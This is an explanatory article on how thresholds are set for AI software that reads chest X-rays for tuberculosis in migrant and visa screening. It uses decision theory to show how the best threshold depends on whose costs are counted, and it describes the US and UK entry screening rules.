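# Who sets the threshold when AI screens visa applicants and migrants for tuberculosis

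## How software reads a chest X-ray for tuberculosis and what the threshold does

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for tuberculosis analyses a digital chest X-ray and gives it an abnormality score, which is higher the more strongly the image suggests the disease. Someone sets a threshold, and the software flags every person whose score reaches it. Health programmes use CAD to look for tuberculosis in places with few radiologists. Many states also require a chest X-ray from people who apply for a visa, a work permit or resettlement, and in some of those systems software now does part of the reading.

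### Tuberculosis and the tests for it

The bacterium *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* causes tuberculosis (TB). It spreads through the air and most often settles in the lungs, causing pulmonary TB. Antibiotics cure most cases. Most people who carry the bacterium never fall ill. Computer-aided detection (CAD) looks for the disease on chest X-rays, while skin or blood tests can detect infection in people who aren't ill.

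The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 10.8 million people developed TB in 2023 and that health services found about three quarters of them. Many of the rest do not feel ill. National surveys have consistently found that about half of the people with laboratory-confirmed TB in the community report no symptoms, according to WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025). A clinic that waits for patients with a cough will miss these people. An X-ray can find them because lung damage from TB may show on an image before the person notices anything.

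An X-ray cannot identify the cause of an abnormality. A pale patch on the lung may be TB, pneumonia, a tumour or the scar of a TB episode that ended decades ago. Readers also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings of the same image. To confirm the disease, a laboratory has to find the bacterium. In the traditional method, called culture, technicians try to grow it from sputum, the mucus a person coughs up from the lungs, which takes weeks. Molecular tests are faster. The best known, Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra, detects the bacterium's genetic material in sputum within hours, according to *WHO announces first prequalification of a tuberculosis diagnostic test* in the laboratory magazine MLO.

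Many people in a screening programme cannot produce sputum, and Xpert can give a false positive many months after successful treatment. Researchers must therefore choose how to check whether a CAD flag was right. Some use a culture standard, based on whether bacteria grow from the person's sputum. Others use a radiological standard, based on what expert radiologists see on the same X-ray. A flag on an old scar that looks like active disease can count as correct under the radiological standard but wrong under the culture standard.

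### From image to flag

A man of fifty who had TB in his twenties and recovered might need a chest X-ray for a work permit. A radiographer takes a frontal image on a digital machine. The software scores the image with a neural network, a program whose settings the developers adjusted on a large collection of labelled X-rays until images with signs of TB received high scores and clear images received low ones. The scar left by the man's TB resembles some of those signs, so he might score 62 on a scale of 0 to 100. The software would flag him at a threshold of 50 but would not flag the same image at a threshold of 70.

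The software is known to have trouble with lung scars from past TB. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 CAD products on the X-rays of 1,032 people from a mobile screening campaign in Viet Nam and compared the scores with Xpert results. A third of these people had had TB before. Seven products performed about as well as at least one of the study's two human readers, but six of those seven were significantly worse at telling who had TB among people with a history of the disease.

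A score of 62 does not mean a 62% chance of disease, since each developer has its own scale. In the Vietnamese study, Lunit's product needed a threshold of 3.0 to catch as many cases as the more experienced human reader, while JF Healthcare's needed 83.4. A clinic that switched from JF Healthcare's product to Lunit's and left the threshold at 83.4 would miss many people with tuberculosis, since Lunit's product missed 24 of the 133 cases even at 20.7.

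WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* for its CAD guidance describes the threshold as defined by the user. In practice, a clinic may also keep the manufacturer's recommended default. Codlin and colleagues noted that some products select a threshold automatically and keep adjusting it as sputum results come in. The user may then never deliberately choose a threshold.

Under WHO's definition of screening, a person flagged by the software still needs diagnostic tests and a clinical assessment. Programmes differ in what happens directly after the flag. In some, the man with the scar and a score of 62 is sent straight for laboratory testing, so he has to cough up sputum and wait for the result. In others, a radiologist looks at his X-ray first. She may recognise the scar and let him go the same day, or she may also suspect tuberculosis and send him for the sputum test.

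Having a radiologist read the images that the software flags means that more cases are missed. If the software catches 90% of people with TB, and the radiologist recognises 90% of those, together they catch 81%. An operator can make up for this by lowering the software's threshold, but the radiologist then has more images to read. So a threshold that suits one programme may not suit another, even if both use the same product on similar people.

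### Counting right and wrong flags

At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of people with TB whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without TB whom it does not flag. The number of people flagged or missed also depends on prevalence, the share of the screened group that has the disease. The table uses WHO's 2025 example of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 1% and a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

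| | Has TB | Does not have TB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 9 | 198 | 207 |
| No flag | 1 | 792 | 793 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 207 people flagged, 9 have TB. This share, 4.3%, is the positive predictive value. It can be very low even when sensitivity and specificity are both fairly high, because healthy people so outnumber the sick that a modest error rate among them produces most of the flags. The value rises with prevalence, which WHO puts at 10 to 20% among people who come to a health facility and undergo triage (the sorting of patients by their likely illness), and typically below 5% in screening. With the test in the table, one flag in three would be correct at a prevalence of 10%, and about one in 220 at 0.1%.

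Screening for TB is hard when few people have it. The modelling team for WHO's 2025 targets required screening to find at least 60% of cases and refer a group in which at least 5% have TB, so that the follow-up diagnostic test can work as its evaluators intended. At a prevalence of 0.1%, no hypothetical test, alone or in a pair, met both conditions.

The sputum test does not correct every wrong flag. In WHO's illustration of 1,000 people, 12 (1.2%) receive a diagnosis, including 8 (80%) of those who have TB. On those rounded figures, 4 of the 12 diagnoses are wrong. WHO also illustrated a test with 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity, which sends only about 25 people to the laboratory. Of these, 6 receive a diagnosis and 5 of the 6 have TB, but half of all cases go undetected. A stricter threshold likewise leads to fewer false diagnoses and more missed cases.

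The number of missed cases, one in the table, is the hardest figure to obtain in practice. Screening normally ends after a negative result, so the 793 people the software did not flag would not give sputum samples. The missed case will not appear in the programme's records unless the person later falls ill and someone links the illness to the screening result.

Changing the threshold changes how many people the software flags correctly and how many it flags wrongly. On the Vietnamese images, Qure.ai's product qXR with a threshold of 44.1 caught 127 of the 133 people with a positive Xpert result and wrongly flagged 461 of the other 899. At 76.5, it caught 109 and wrongly flagged 307. The higher threshold therefore spared 154 people an unnecessary sputum test but missed 18 more cases. The images alone aren't enough to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

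A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these trade-offs by plotting sensitivity against the share of people without TB whom the software wrongly flags, with one point for each possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with TB scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. In the Vietnamese study, the three best products had an AUC of 0.82 and the weakest had 0.50.

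Developers and researchers often quote the AUC, but it summarises performance across every threshold, so it is a poor guide to performance at the one a clinic uses. InferVision's product had a slightly higher AUC than OXIPIT's, 0.76 against 0.73. But when Codlin and colleagues set both to match the experienced reader's sensitivity, OXIPIT's product correctly left 41% of the people without TB unflagged, compared with 26% for InferVision's. A buyer who wanted to miss very few cases would have chosen the worse product by comparing AUCs alone.

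### What WHO recommends

In 2021 WHO recommended that programmes may use CAD in place of human readers to interpret digital chest X-rays, for both screening and triage, among people aged 15 and older in populations for which it recommends TB screening. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation unchanged in a guideline on TB and comorbidities.

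The evidence came from three independent evaluations of three products: CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR. For each product, the evaluators chose the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity against laboratory results, then compared its specificity with that of human readers. The ranges overlapped so much that WHO's expert group saw little difference between software and people. This supports the claim that CAD can match a human reader once someone has found the right threshold. The evaluators could find it because they had laboratory results, but a clinic that installs the software has no such results at the start, and the recommendation does not specify a score to use. WHO expects programmes to choose a sensitivity target and calibrate on local data. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a programmatic decision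 as well as a technical one.

It is less clear how far the recommendation applies to entry screening. WHO's 2025 summary of its guidance recommends community-based screening for groups with a high risk of TB and limited access to health care, and gives migrants and refugees as examples. That description fits a refugee in a camp well, but it does not obviously fit an engineer applying for a work visa from a capital city with good hospitals.

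On 11 June 2025 WHO approved six CAD products for TB screening. EATG, a European HIV patients' organisation, reprinted the announcement as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). According to the announcement, manufacturers submitted their software in response to an open call, the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND) in Geneva tested it on an independent platform, and a WHO advisory group judged the results. FIND's report, an annex to WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), treats community screening and screening in health facilities as separate uses. WHO also noted in the announcement that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before they start treatment.

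In 2026 WHO opened its prequalification scheme, which vets the quality and safety of medical products, to CAD software on a pilot basis. The draft technical requirements that WHO (2024) published for comment cover software that replaces the human reader but not software that assists one. They also leave it to programme managers and health ministries to decide whether CAD benefits a particular population. A product can therefore pass prequalification before anyone has considered whether its threshold suits the people being screened.

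WHO has also published accuracy targets for screening tests of any kind. Its 2014 minimum was 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, according to WHO's *Recommendations for tools for systematic screening for TB disease*. WHO replaced these targets in August 2025 (WHO, 2025). For a test used as a single screening step, the new minimum is 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the optimum is 95% for both. If a second screening test follows, a specificity of 60% is enough. For simple, cheap tests that could reach poorly served areas, WHO accepts a sensitivity of 60% if specificity reaches 98%. Raising the minimum specificity for a single-step test from 70% to 80% cuts the number of wrong flags in the group of 1,000 from 297 to 198.

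WHO wrote these targets for test developers and calls them indicative rather than absolute, but researchers also use them to choose thresholds. In *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) tested the software on 1,890 X-rays and chose the threshold at which its sensitivity met the WHO target. Nine in ten people in the study had at least one TB symptom, so the choice is reasonable for them. It is harder to defend for a group of mostly healthy visa applicants, because the same sensitivity could mean far more people wrongly flagged for each case found.

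### Whose intention

WHO gives two main purposes for TB screening: to treat the sick person early and to reduce transmission in the community. Both are strong reasons to avoid missing a case, and so to set a low threshold, as long as a wrongly flagged person faces little more than a sputum test. WHO's expert group also noted that failing to detect disease has different ethical consequences for people who seek care and people who do not. Most applicants are in the second group, since they come to the clinic because a government requires it. WHO's *Computer-aided detection* still listed how acceptable patients find CAD as an open research question.

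In use, a CAD system consists of a score, a threshold and what happens to people who score above it. A government that wants no infectious traveller to arrive, a clinic with too few radiologists and a healthy applicant with a scar on one lung could each want a different threshold for the same software. Whether the system works as intended therefore depends on whose intentions are meant.

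## Decision theory: why the best threshold depends on whose costs are counted

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can be used to weigh wrong flags against missed cases by assigning a cost to each and choosing the action with the lower expected cost. The calculation is simple, but the costs are hard to set because they fall on different people and each party tends to count its own.

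### From costs to a probability

Suppose an applicant has TB with probability *p*. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong flag (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative). If the clinic flags the applicant, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If the clinic lets the applicant go, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is at least as good when

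*p* × C_FN ≥ (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to *p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The best probability threshold depends only on the cost ratio, C_FN / C_FP, which is the number of wrong flags the decision-maker would accept to avoid one missed case. A decision-maker with a ratio of 99 should flag every applicant whose probability of TB is at least 1 in 100.

C_FN here means the extra harm of missing a case rather than finding it, since finding a case has costs too. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give an example from ovarian cancer. They put the chance of death or severe illness at 95% if doctors miss the cancer and 15% if they find it, a difference of 80 points. An unnecessary operation carries a 5% risk of serious complications. The threshold probability is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

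Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine with *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which gives one threshold for testing a patient and a higher one for treating without a test. The testing threshold applies to TB screening, where a flag is a decision to test. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues added a term for the decision-maker's own values. In their model, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the harms of the disease has a threshold twice as high.

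The values in the formula usually come from a patient, or from a doctor who has talked to one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. They expect the threshold to be lower for a patient with young children and higher for one who dislikes invasive procedures. A visa clinic that applies one threshold to every applicant cannot adjust it to each person's circumstances and preferences.

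### From a probability to a score

CAD software produces an abnormality score, and the rule above needs a probability. The link is the likelihood ratio of a score: how many times more common that score is among people with TB than among people without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the X-ray by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. If *P* is the prevalence, the odds beforehand are *P* / (1 − *P*), and the rule becomes: flag when

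likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − *P*) / *P*) ÷ cost ratio.

With a cost ratio of 99, the likelihood ratio has to reach 1 at a prevalence of 1%, 3.4 at 0.3%, and 10 at 0.1%. Higher scores generally have higher likelihood ratios, so the right score threshold rises as the disease becomes rarer, even if the decision-maker's values stay the same. If a programme copies its score threshold from a clinic where one patient in ten has TB to a visa centre where one applicant in a thousand does, it has changed its cost ratio, probably without noticing.

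The score that corresponds to a given risk also differs between groups in one place. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened people around Kampala with the product qXR for *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*. A 1% chance of a positive Xpert test corresponded to a score of 0.11 for men aged 15 to 39 and 0.44 for women aged 40 and over. Applying a single cost ratio to both groups therefore requires two score thresholds.

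### Two thresholds for 100,000 applicants

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 applicants, 0.3%, or 300 people, have TB. Threshold A has 90% sensitivity and 84% specificity, and threshold B has 79% and 95%. Both pairs of figures are rounded from Sung and colleagues' estimates for qXR at scores of 0.1 (A) and 0.5 (B, the manufacturer's default).

| | Threshold A | Threshold B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
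| Cases flagged | 270 | 237 | 33 |
| Cases missed | 30 | 63 | 33 |
| Wrong flags | 15,952 | 4,985 | 10,967 |

Threshold A finds 33 more cases than B and wrongly flags 10,967 more people, or about 332 wrong flags for each extra case. A is therefore the better choice only for someone whose cost ratio is above 332. Of the 11,000 people whom A flags and B does not, 0.3% have TB, which is no higher than the rate among all applicants.

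If prevalence drops to 0.1%, A finds 11 more cases but wrongly flags 10,989 more people, or 999 for each extra case found. In a clinic where 10% of patients have TB, it would wrongly flag 9 more people for each extra case. All three places use the same software and the same two thresholds, and the example assumes that sensitivity and specificity are also the same.

Decision curve analysis, the method that Vickers and colleagues explain, extends the comparison to every possible cost ratio. It gives each option a net benefit: the number of cases found, minus the number of wrong flags divided by the cost ratio. At a cost ratio of 100, A has a net benefit of 110 cases and B of 187. At 1,000, A has 254 and B 232. Flagging nobody always scores zero, and flagging all 100,000 applicants finds 300 cases at the price of 99,700 wrong flags. Comparing these four options at 0.3% prevalence gives the following:

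| Cost ratio | Best of the four options |
|---|---|
| Below 21 | Flag no one |
| 21 to 332 | Threshold B |
| 332 to 2,792 | Threshold A |
| Above 2,792 | Flag everyone |

Whether a cost ratio above 332 is plausible depends partly on what follows a wrong flag. Most wrongly flagged people then have a negative sputum test, but some are wrongly diagnosed with TB. *Is Scale-Up Worth It?* (Dowdy, Cattamanchi and colleagues, 2011) cites an early trial in which Xpert was 99.2% specific. At that rate, a single Xpert test would give a wrong diagnosis to about 128 applicants under A and 40 under B. A would therefore produce 88 more wrong diagnoses than B, or 2.7 for each of the 33 extra cases it finds. The paper also reports that clinicians in Ecuador, Laos, Nepal and Rwanda were willing to treat two people without TB to avoid one undiagnosed case. By that standard, A already produces too many wrong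 diagnoses for each extra case, though a second test before treatment would improve the ratio.

Economists have reached far more permissive thresholds. Dowdy and colleagues mention an argument that in Rwanda it would be cost-effective to treat 29 people who don't have TB for each additional real case. They think few patients or doctors would accept this. They attribute the figure to calculations that weigh cheap drugs against very expensive untreated TB, which makes almost any test that finds more cases look worthwhile. *What if They Don't Have Tuberculosis?* (Houben, Lalli and colleagues, 2018) lists what a wrongly diagnosed person goes through: at least six months of treatment, a risk of liver damage of 1 in 50 or more, lost wages, stigma, and sometimes a delay in finding the pneumonia or lung cancer that caused the abnormality.

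### Each party's costs

McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) observed that the best cut-off on a test depends on whether the physician is concerned with health costs, financial costs or information. In entry screening, it also depends on whose health and whose money are counted.

The dollar amounts below are illustrative. For each person flagged, sputum tests cost $90, the screening authority spends $10 on casework, and the applicant loses $500 through travel, missed work and delay. A missed case costs the destination country $40,000 in treatment, contact tracing and further infections. It costs the applicant $17,000 in worse illness, after subtracting the cost of the delay that an early diagnosis would have caused. The operator expects to pay an average of $2,000 in penalties per missed case. The last column applies the ranges from the previous table.

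| Whose costs count | Wrong flag | Missed case | Cost ratio | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that pays for follow-up tests | $100 | $40,000 | 400 | Threshold A |
| Authority whose applicants pay for them | $10 | $40,000 | 4,000 | Flag everyone |
| Operator with a fixed fee per applicant | $20 | $2,000 | 100 | Threshold B |
| Operator that profits from follow-up tests | $30 gain | $2,000 | none | Flag everyone |
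| Applicant with TB | cannot happen | $17,000 | none | Flag everyone |
| Applicant without TB | $590 | cannot happen | none | Flag no one |
| Applicant who does not know | $590 | $17,000 | 29 | Threshold B |
| Authority and applicants together | $600 | $57,000 | 95 | Threshold B |

The first two rows describe the same screening programme and differ only in who pays the laboratory. Moving the $90 bill from the authority to the applicant changes nobody's health, but it makes wrong flags ten times cheaper for the authority and changes its best option from A to flagging everyone. Who pays makes no difference in the last row, which counts the $90 either way.

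An operator paid by volume may want a high or a low threshold, depending on what it is paid for. If it receives a fixed fee per applicant, each flag adds work but no income, so it may prefer a high threshold. If it sells the follow-up tests, each flag adds income, and only its laboratory's capacity or the authority's supervision would discourage it from setting the threshold very low.

Applicants with and without TB have opposite interests, but hardly any applicants know for certain which group they are in. With these numbers, an applicant who doesn't know has a cost ratio of 29, which is just high enough for them to prefer threshold B to no screening and far too low for them to prefer A.

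A more accurate product would benefit everyone except the operator that sells follow-up tests. If specificity at threshold A rose from 84% to 90% with no loss of sensitivity, the software would wrongly flag 5,982 fewer people. The parties disagree about people with middling scores, for whom the software provides little information and the choice depends almost entirely on the costs.

Published models of other institutions have the same structure. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a decision-maker minimises its own loss by accepting only people whose probability of a good outcome exceeds a cut-off set by its own costs. One version of the model assigns no cost to rejecting someone, which suits lending and hiring, where the institution never learns how a rejected person would have turned out. An authority whose applicants pay for their own tests is close to that position.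 A lender still has a reason to accept good borrowers, since it earns interest on them. The nearest equivalent for an authority is the benefit of admitting a healthy worker or student on time, which a health department setting the threshold may leave out.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) reaches a more reassuring result for lending, where a bank that maximises its own profit does no harm on average to the group it lends to. The result assumes that any loan worth making for the bank also benefits the borrower, because the bank loses the whole loan if the borrower defaults and gains only the interest if the borrower repays. The assumption also fits the table above, since an authority with a cost ratio of 400 lets through only applicants whose probability of TB is below 1 in 401, and all of them benefit. But the conclusion does not carry over to TB screening, because a wrongly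 flagged applicant loses $590, while a refused borrower in the lending model ends up no worse off.

### Rules that stand in for costs

Programmes rarely write down a cost ratio. They choose a threshold by some other rule, but that threshold is still best only for certain cost ratios. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) calls decision thresholds "value-laden" for this reason.

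In 1950 the statistician William Youden proposed rating a test by J, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest J. Thresholds A and B both have a J of 0.74, so J does not favor either one. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) derives the general condition that the ROC curve has a slope of one where J is highest, so the likelihood ratio there is also one.

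Youden wrote that his index, J, treats the two kinds of mistake as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half the population has the disease. J implies that missing a case is (1 − *P*) / *P* times as bad as a wrong flag, where *P* is the prevalence. That ratio is 332 at a prevalence of 0.3% and 999 at 0.1%. At these prevalences, a researcher who picks J because it seems neutral therefore accepts hundreds of wrong flags to find one more case. Smits finds it hard to imagine that a decision-maker's view of the two errors would vary with the population in this way. He defends J for low-prevalence screening if a positive result only directs a person to see a doctor. That defence applies to entry screening only if a flag is about as small a burden for the applicant.

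In a Ghanaian study, J erred in the other direction and set the threshold too high. Adusi-Poku, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana*, tested 701 patients with symptoms, 49% of whom had TB because of how the sample was built. In such a group, J implies a cost ratio of about 1. It selected a CAD4TB score of 68, which caught 85.1% of cases, against 91.5% at the manufacturer's default of 51. With an Xpert test priced at $43.90 and a year of healthy life valued at $1,103, moving from 51 to 68 saved $2,985 in tests but left the programme with a net loss of $19,662 because of the harm to the patients it missed.

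The paper recommends a third threshold, 56, although its figures show the default coming out about $6 better. The calculation counts only the price of the test as the cost of a wrong flag. Adding $1 for each wrongly flagged patient's time would have made 56 come out better than the default.

Another common rule is to require a sensitivity of 90%, the figure in WHO's targets. In the example this means choosing A, which is the best choice when the cost ratio is above 9 at a prevalence of 10%, above 332 at 0.3% and above 999 at 0.1%. The ranking of thresholds depends on the aim. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, a South African comparison of 12 products, looked for each product's best threshold under several aims: 90% sensitivity, 80% sensitivity, 70% specificity, or flagging 10% of X-rays.

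A Médecins Sans Frontières project in Manila set its threshold to match its human readers and to fit its laboratory's capacity. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project's radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for an Xpert test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through CAD4TB, ranked the scores and found that the 224th highest was 27. They started at 25 to favour sensitivity. The laboratory could handle about 30 samples from the 87 people the team might screen in a day, which also came to 35%. After two weeks the software was flagging 37.5% of people, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32.

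The project's records allow a rough estimate of the cost ratio behind that last step. For every 1,000 people screened, a threshold of 28 led to about 49 positive Xpert results and 274 negative ones, while a threshold of 32 led to about 42 and 201. The change avoided about 73 tests on people without TB but missed about 7 more cases, or roughly 11 tests per case. This figure is approximate because different people were screened in the two periods, but it is far below 332. The team need not have thought a missed case was only 11 times as bad as a wasted test, because they were also limited by the number of test machines they had. That limit reflected an earlier decision about money, and they bought two more machines during the project.

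Setting the threshold to match human readers carries over, at best, their cost ratio between missed cases and false alarms, and only if the software ranks people about as well as they do. A matched flag rate also depends on where the readers worked. Flagging 35% of 100,000 applicants at a visa centre would mean 35,000 flags to look for 300 cases.

Sung and colleagues were more open about capacity. They chose the scores at which one Xpert test in 50, or one in 100, would be positive, which correspond to cost ratios of 49 and 99. In *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of CAD thresholds, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) go further and call the trade-off a normative decision that should involve the affected communities.

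### The applicant's gains and other people's harm

There are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that low thresholds benefit the authority while harming the applicant.

According to *A comparative examination of tuberculosis immigration medical screening programs*, screening migrants leads to earlier detection and fewer hospital stays, and in some situations may shorten the infectious period by as much as a third. The $17,000 in the table stands for gains of this kind to applicants with TB. If a wrong flag costs $590, an applicant who does not know whether they have TB would prefer threshold A only if early detection were worth about $196,000 to them. It would be easier to reduce the cost of a wrong flag. If free tests and quick decisions brought it down to about $50, the same applicant would prefer A with early detection still valued at $17,000.

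The harm from a missed case is uncertain as well. Houben and colleagues point to indirect evidence that most people whose TB a first test misses later start treatment by another route, which makes a missed case less harmful than studies assume when they treat it as fatal. A wrong flag may also have some value, because a person with an abnormal X-ray and a negative sputum test could benefit from follow-up, if the destination country offers it. *Tuberculosis in migrants moving from high-incidence to low-incidence countries* followed 519,955 people screened before entry to England, Wales and Northern Ireland and found a higher risk of TB after migration among those with abnormal X-rays.

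Applicants also differ from one another. No survey of visa applicants appears in this literature, but surveys on cancer screening show that preferences can vary widely. Participants in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* would accept 205 additional false positives for one life saved. The same paper cites a breast cancer study in which women accepted about 48, and another in which 37% of respondents would tolerate 10,000. A false alarm can also have lasting effects. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes European research that found psychological effects three years after a false-positive mammogram, and an American study in which the anxiety had gone within a year. All these women were considering a test for their own benefit, and a false alarm would not have delayed a job or a family reunion, so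 they may accept more false positives than visa applicants would.

A single threshold also spreads the burden unevenly. The man with the old scar faces the same costs as any other applicant but is much more likely to be wrongly flagged. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) lists costs that vary between individuals and effects on other people among the reasons to depart from a simple threshold rule. In TB, the effects on other people may matter most.

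Someone whose TB is missed can infect family, colleagues and strangers, who didn't choose the threshold either. An applicant's own cost ratio of 29 leaves out the harm to them, so it can't be the right ratio for a public programme. Dowdy and colleagues note that most economic analyses of TB tests omit the cost of transmission. The destination country has further reasons to put a high value on finding each case. In *Tuberculosis in migrants*, Scandurra, Degeling and colleagues (2020) describe TB in low-incidence countries as mainly an imported disease, and its control among migrants as pivotal to eliminating it there.

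With the costs in the table, threshold A becomes the best option for the authority and applicants combined once a missed case costs about $199,000 in total. About $182,000 of that would have to be harm to people other than the applicant. A case that led to several others, or one involving a drug-resistant strain, might well cause that much harm.

An authority can also undercount the harm of a missed case. Sayed, Posey and colleagues (2020), in *Cost effectiveness analysis of implementing tuberculosis screening*, modelled screening for temporary workers from Mexico and India before they travel to the United States. They weighed the programme's costs and estimated how many active cases would be diagnosed in the United States. A calculation limited to these figures omits the infections that early treatment prevents in the country of origin, a secondary benefit listed in *A comparative examination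 of tuberculosis immigration medical screening programs*.

A low threshold may therefore be the right one. But when applicants pay for the tests, the authority's preference for a low threshold is weak evidence of that, because it would choose one whether the harm to others was moderate or enormous. If each wrong flag costs the authority $10, it does better with threshold A than with B once a missed case costs it more than about $3,300, and better still by flagging everyone once a missed case costs it more than about $28,000.

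## What entry rules do to a person who is flagged

A government's entry rules largely determine how a wrong flag affects an applicant. They set how many tests follow a suspicious X-ray, how long the applicant waits, who pays, and what happens to someone who has TB. They also determine who may read the X-ray, and therefore how much of the reading an operator could have software do.

### The American sequence

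About 550,000 immigrants and refugees apply to enter the United States each year, according to Lee, Fox and colleagues (2024) in *Development and validation of a deep learning model*. Before they travel, they must have a medical examination abroad. Panel physicians, who are local doctors with an agreement with the US State Department, examine them under rules from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lee and colleagues say the aims are to keep TB out of the country by finding and treating infectious cases before they travel, and to reduce illness and death among the applicants.

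CDC's *Tuberculosis Technical Instructions for Panel Physicians* require a chest X-ray for every applicant aged 15 or over, even in countries where TB is rare. In countries with at least 20 new cases a year per 100,000 people, everyone aged two or over also has a blood test for infection, but adults still need the X-ray if the result is negative. A board-certified radiologist reads the image within three days, and the panel physician reviews it.

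An applicant needs sputum tests if they have a suspicious X-ray, symptoms of TB or a known HIV infection. They give three samples at least 24 hours apart, early in the morning, before eating or brushing their teeth, while a health worker watches. The laboratory checks each sample for bacteria under a microscope (a smear) and starts three cultures from it. It also runs a molecular test on the first sample. An applicant who cannot cough up sputum breathes in a salt mist to loosen it. If that fails, CDC accepts stool samples, fluid from the stomach or, as a last resort, samples that a doctor takes from the lungs through a flexible tube.

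Most of the delay comes from the cultures. The laboratory cannot report a negative result until liquid cultures have incubated for six weeks and solid ones for eight, and CDC does not accept a negative molecular test in their place. CDC makes an exception for children aged 10 or under, who may travel on negative smears and a negative molecular test if their X-ray shows no cavities or extensive disease, they have no forceful, productive cough, and they have had no known contact with an infectious case of multidrug-resistant TB. An adult with the same results has to wait for the cultures. The exception has a medical basis, since young children seldom spread TB, but it also shows that CDC is willing to weigh the delay against the risk. It could do the same for adults with a small scar and no symptoms. A shorter wait would reduce the harm done by each wrong flag and make a low threshold easier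 to defend.

If every culture is negative, the applicant may travel. If even one grows *M. tuberculosis*, the applicant has what CDC calls a Class A condition and must complete treatment before traveling. A health worker watches in person as the patient swallows each dose, and doses taken on a video call or alone at the weekend do not count. Applicants who choose treatment outside this system must wait a year after finishing it before repeating the examination, so a six-month course delays them by eighteen months. In exceptional cases the Department of Homeland Security can waive the requirement to finish treatment before travel, but the patient needs written approval from a doctor in the United States and from the state and local health departments.

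The tests after the flag are less independent of the X-ray than they look, because earlier TB could cause both the flag and a positive result that appears to confirm it. If the radiologist finds the scar from his earlier TB suspicious, the man gives sputum for testing. CDC warns that genetic material from dead bacteria can make the molecular test positive in people who have had TB before. The physician may begin treatment on that result. If the cultures later come back negative, CDC leaves the diagnosis to the physician's judgement.

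A small group of applicants count as Class A because of a suspicious chest X-ray, even if every sputum test is negative. These are applicants who have TB outside the lungs, such as in the bones.

### The British certificate

The United Kingdom instead requires a certificate from most people who apply to come for more than six months if they have recently spent at least six months in any of about 100 listed countries, under Free Movement's *Immigration Rules Appendix Tuberculosis Tb* (2026). Only a government-approved doctor can issue it, and the doctor must confirm that the applicant does not have active TB in the lungs. UK officials do not process the visa application without it, according to the government's guidance page *Tuberculosis screening*.

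From 2019, approved clinics followed Public Health England's *UK Tuberculosis Technical Instructions (UKTBTI)* (2019), which required an X-ray from age 11. A designated radiologist read it, usually within a day, and anyone whose image suggested active or old TB had to give three sputum samples. The government published a new edition on 1 December 2026, on the page for UK Visas and Immigration's *UK tuberculosis technical instructions* (2013).

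Because of the word "old", the man with the scar would have had to give sputum even if a radiologist had been certain that his TB had healed decades ago. A radiologist who reads after the software can correct wrong flags only if the rules let her dismiss what she recognises as a scar. Flagging him is an error by the culture standard, but under the 2019 instructions it is what the screening authority asked for.

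Radiologists reported what they saw with 18 numbered codes that the UK took from Canada's immigration department. The codes run from minor findings, such as a single fibrous streak, to cavities and soft lesions that probably represent active disease. Between them is a group of minor findings "occasionally associated with TB infection", including calcified nodules with distinct borders. The list does not specify where old TB begins, so each radiologist had to decide. Lee and colleagues explain that the American examination lists calcified nodules among the abnormalities that do not suggest TB. A threshold tuned to match radiologists using one country's list might therefore flag too many or too few people under the other's.

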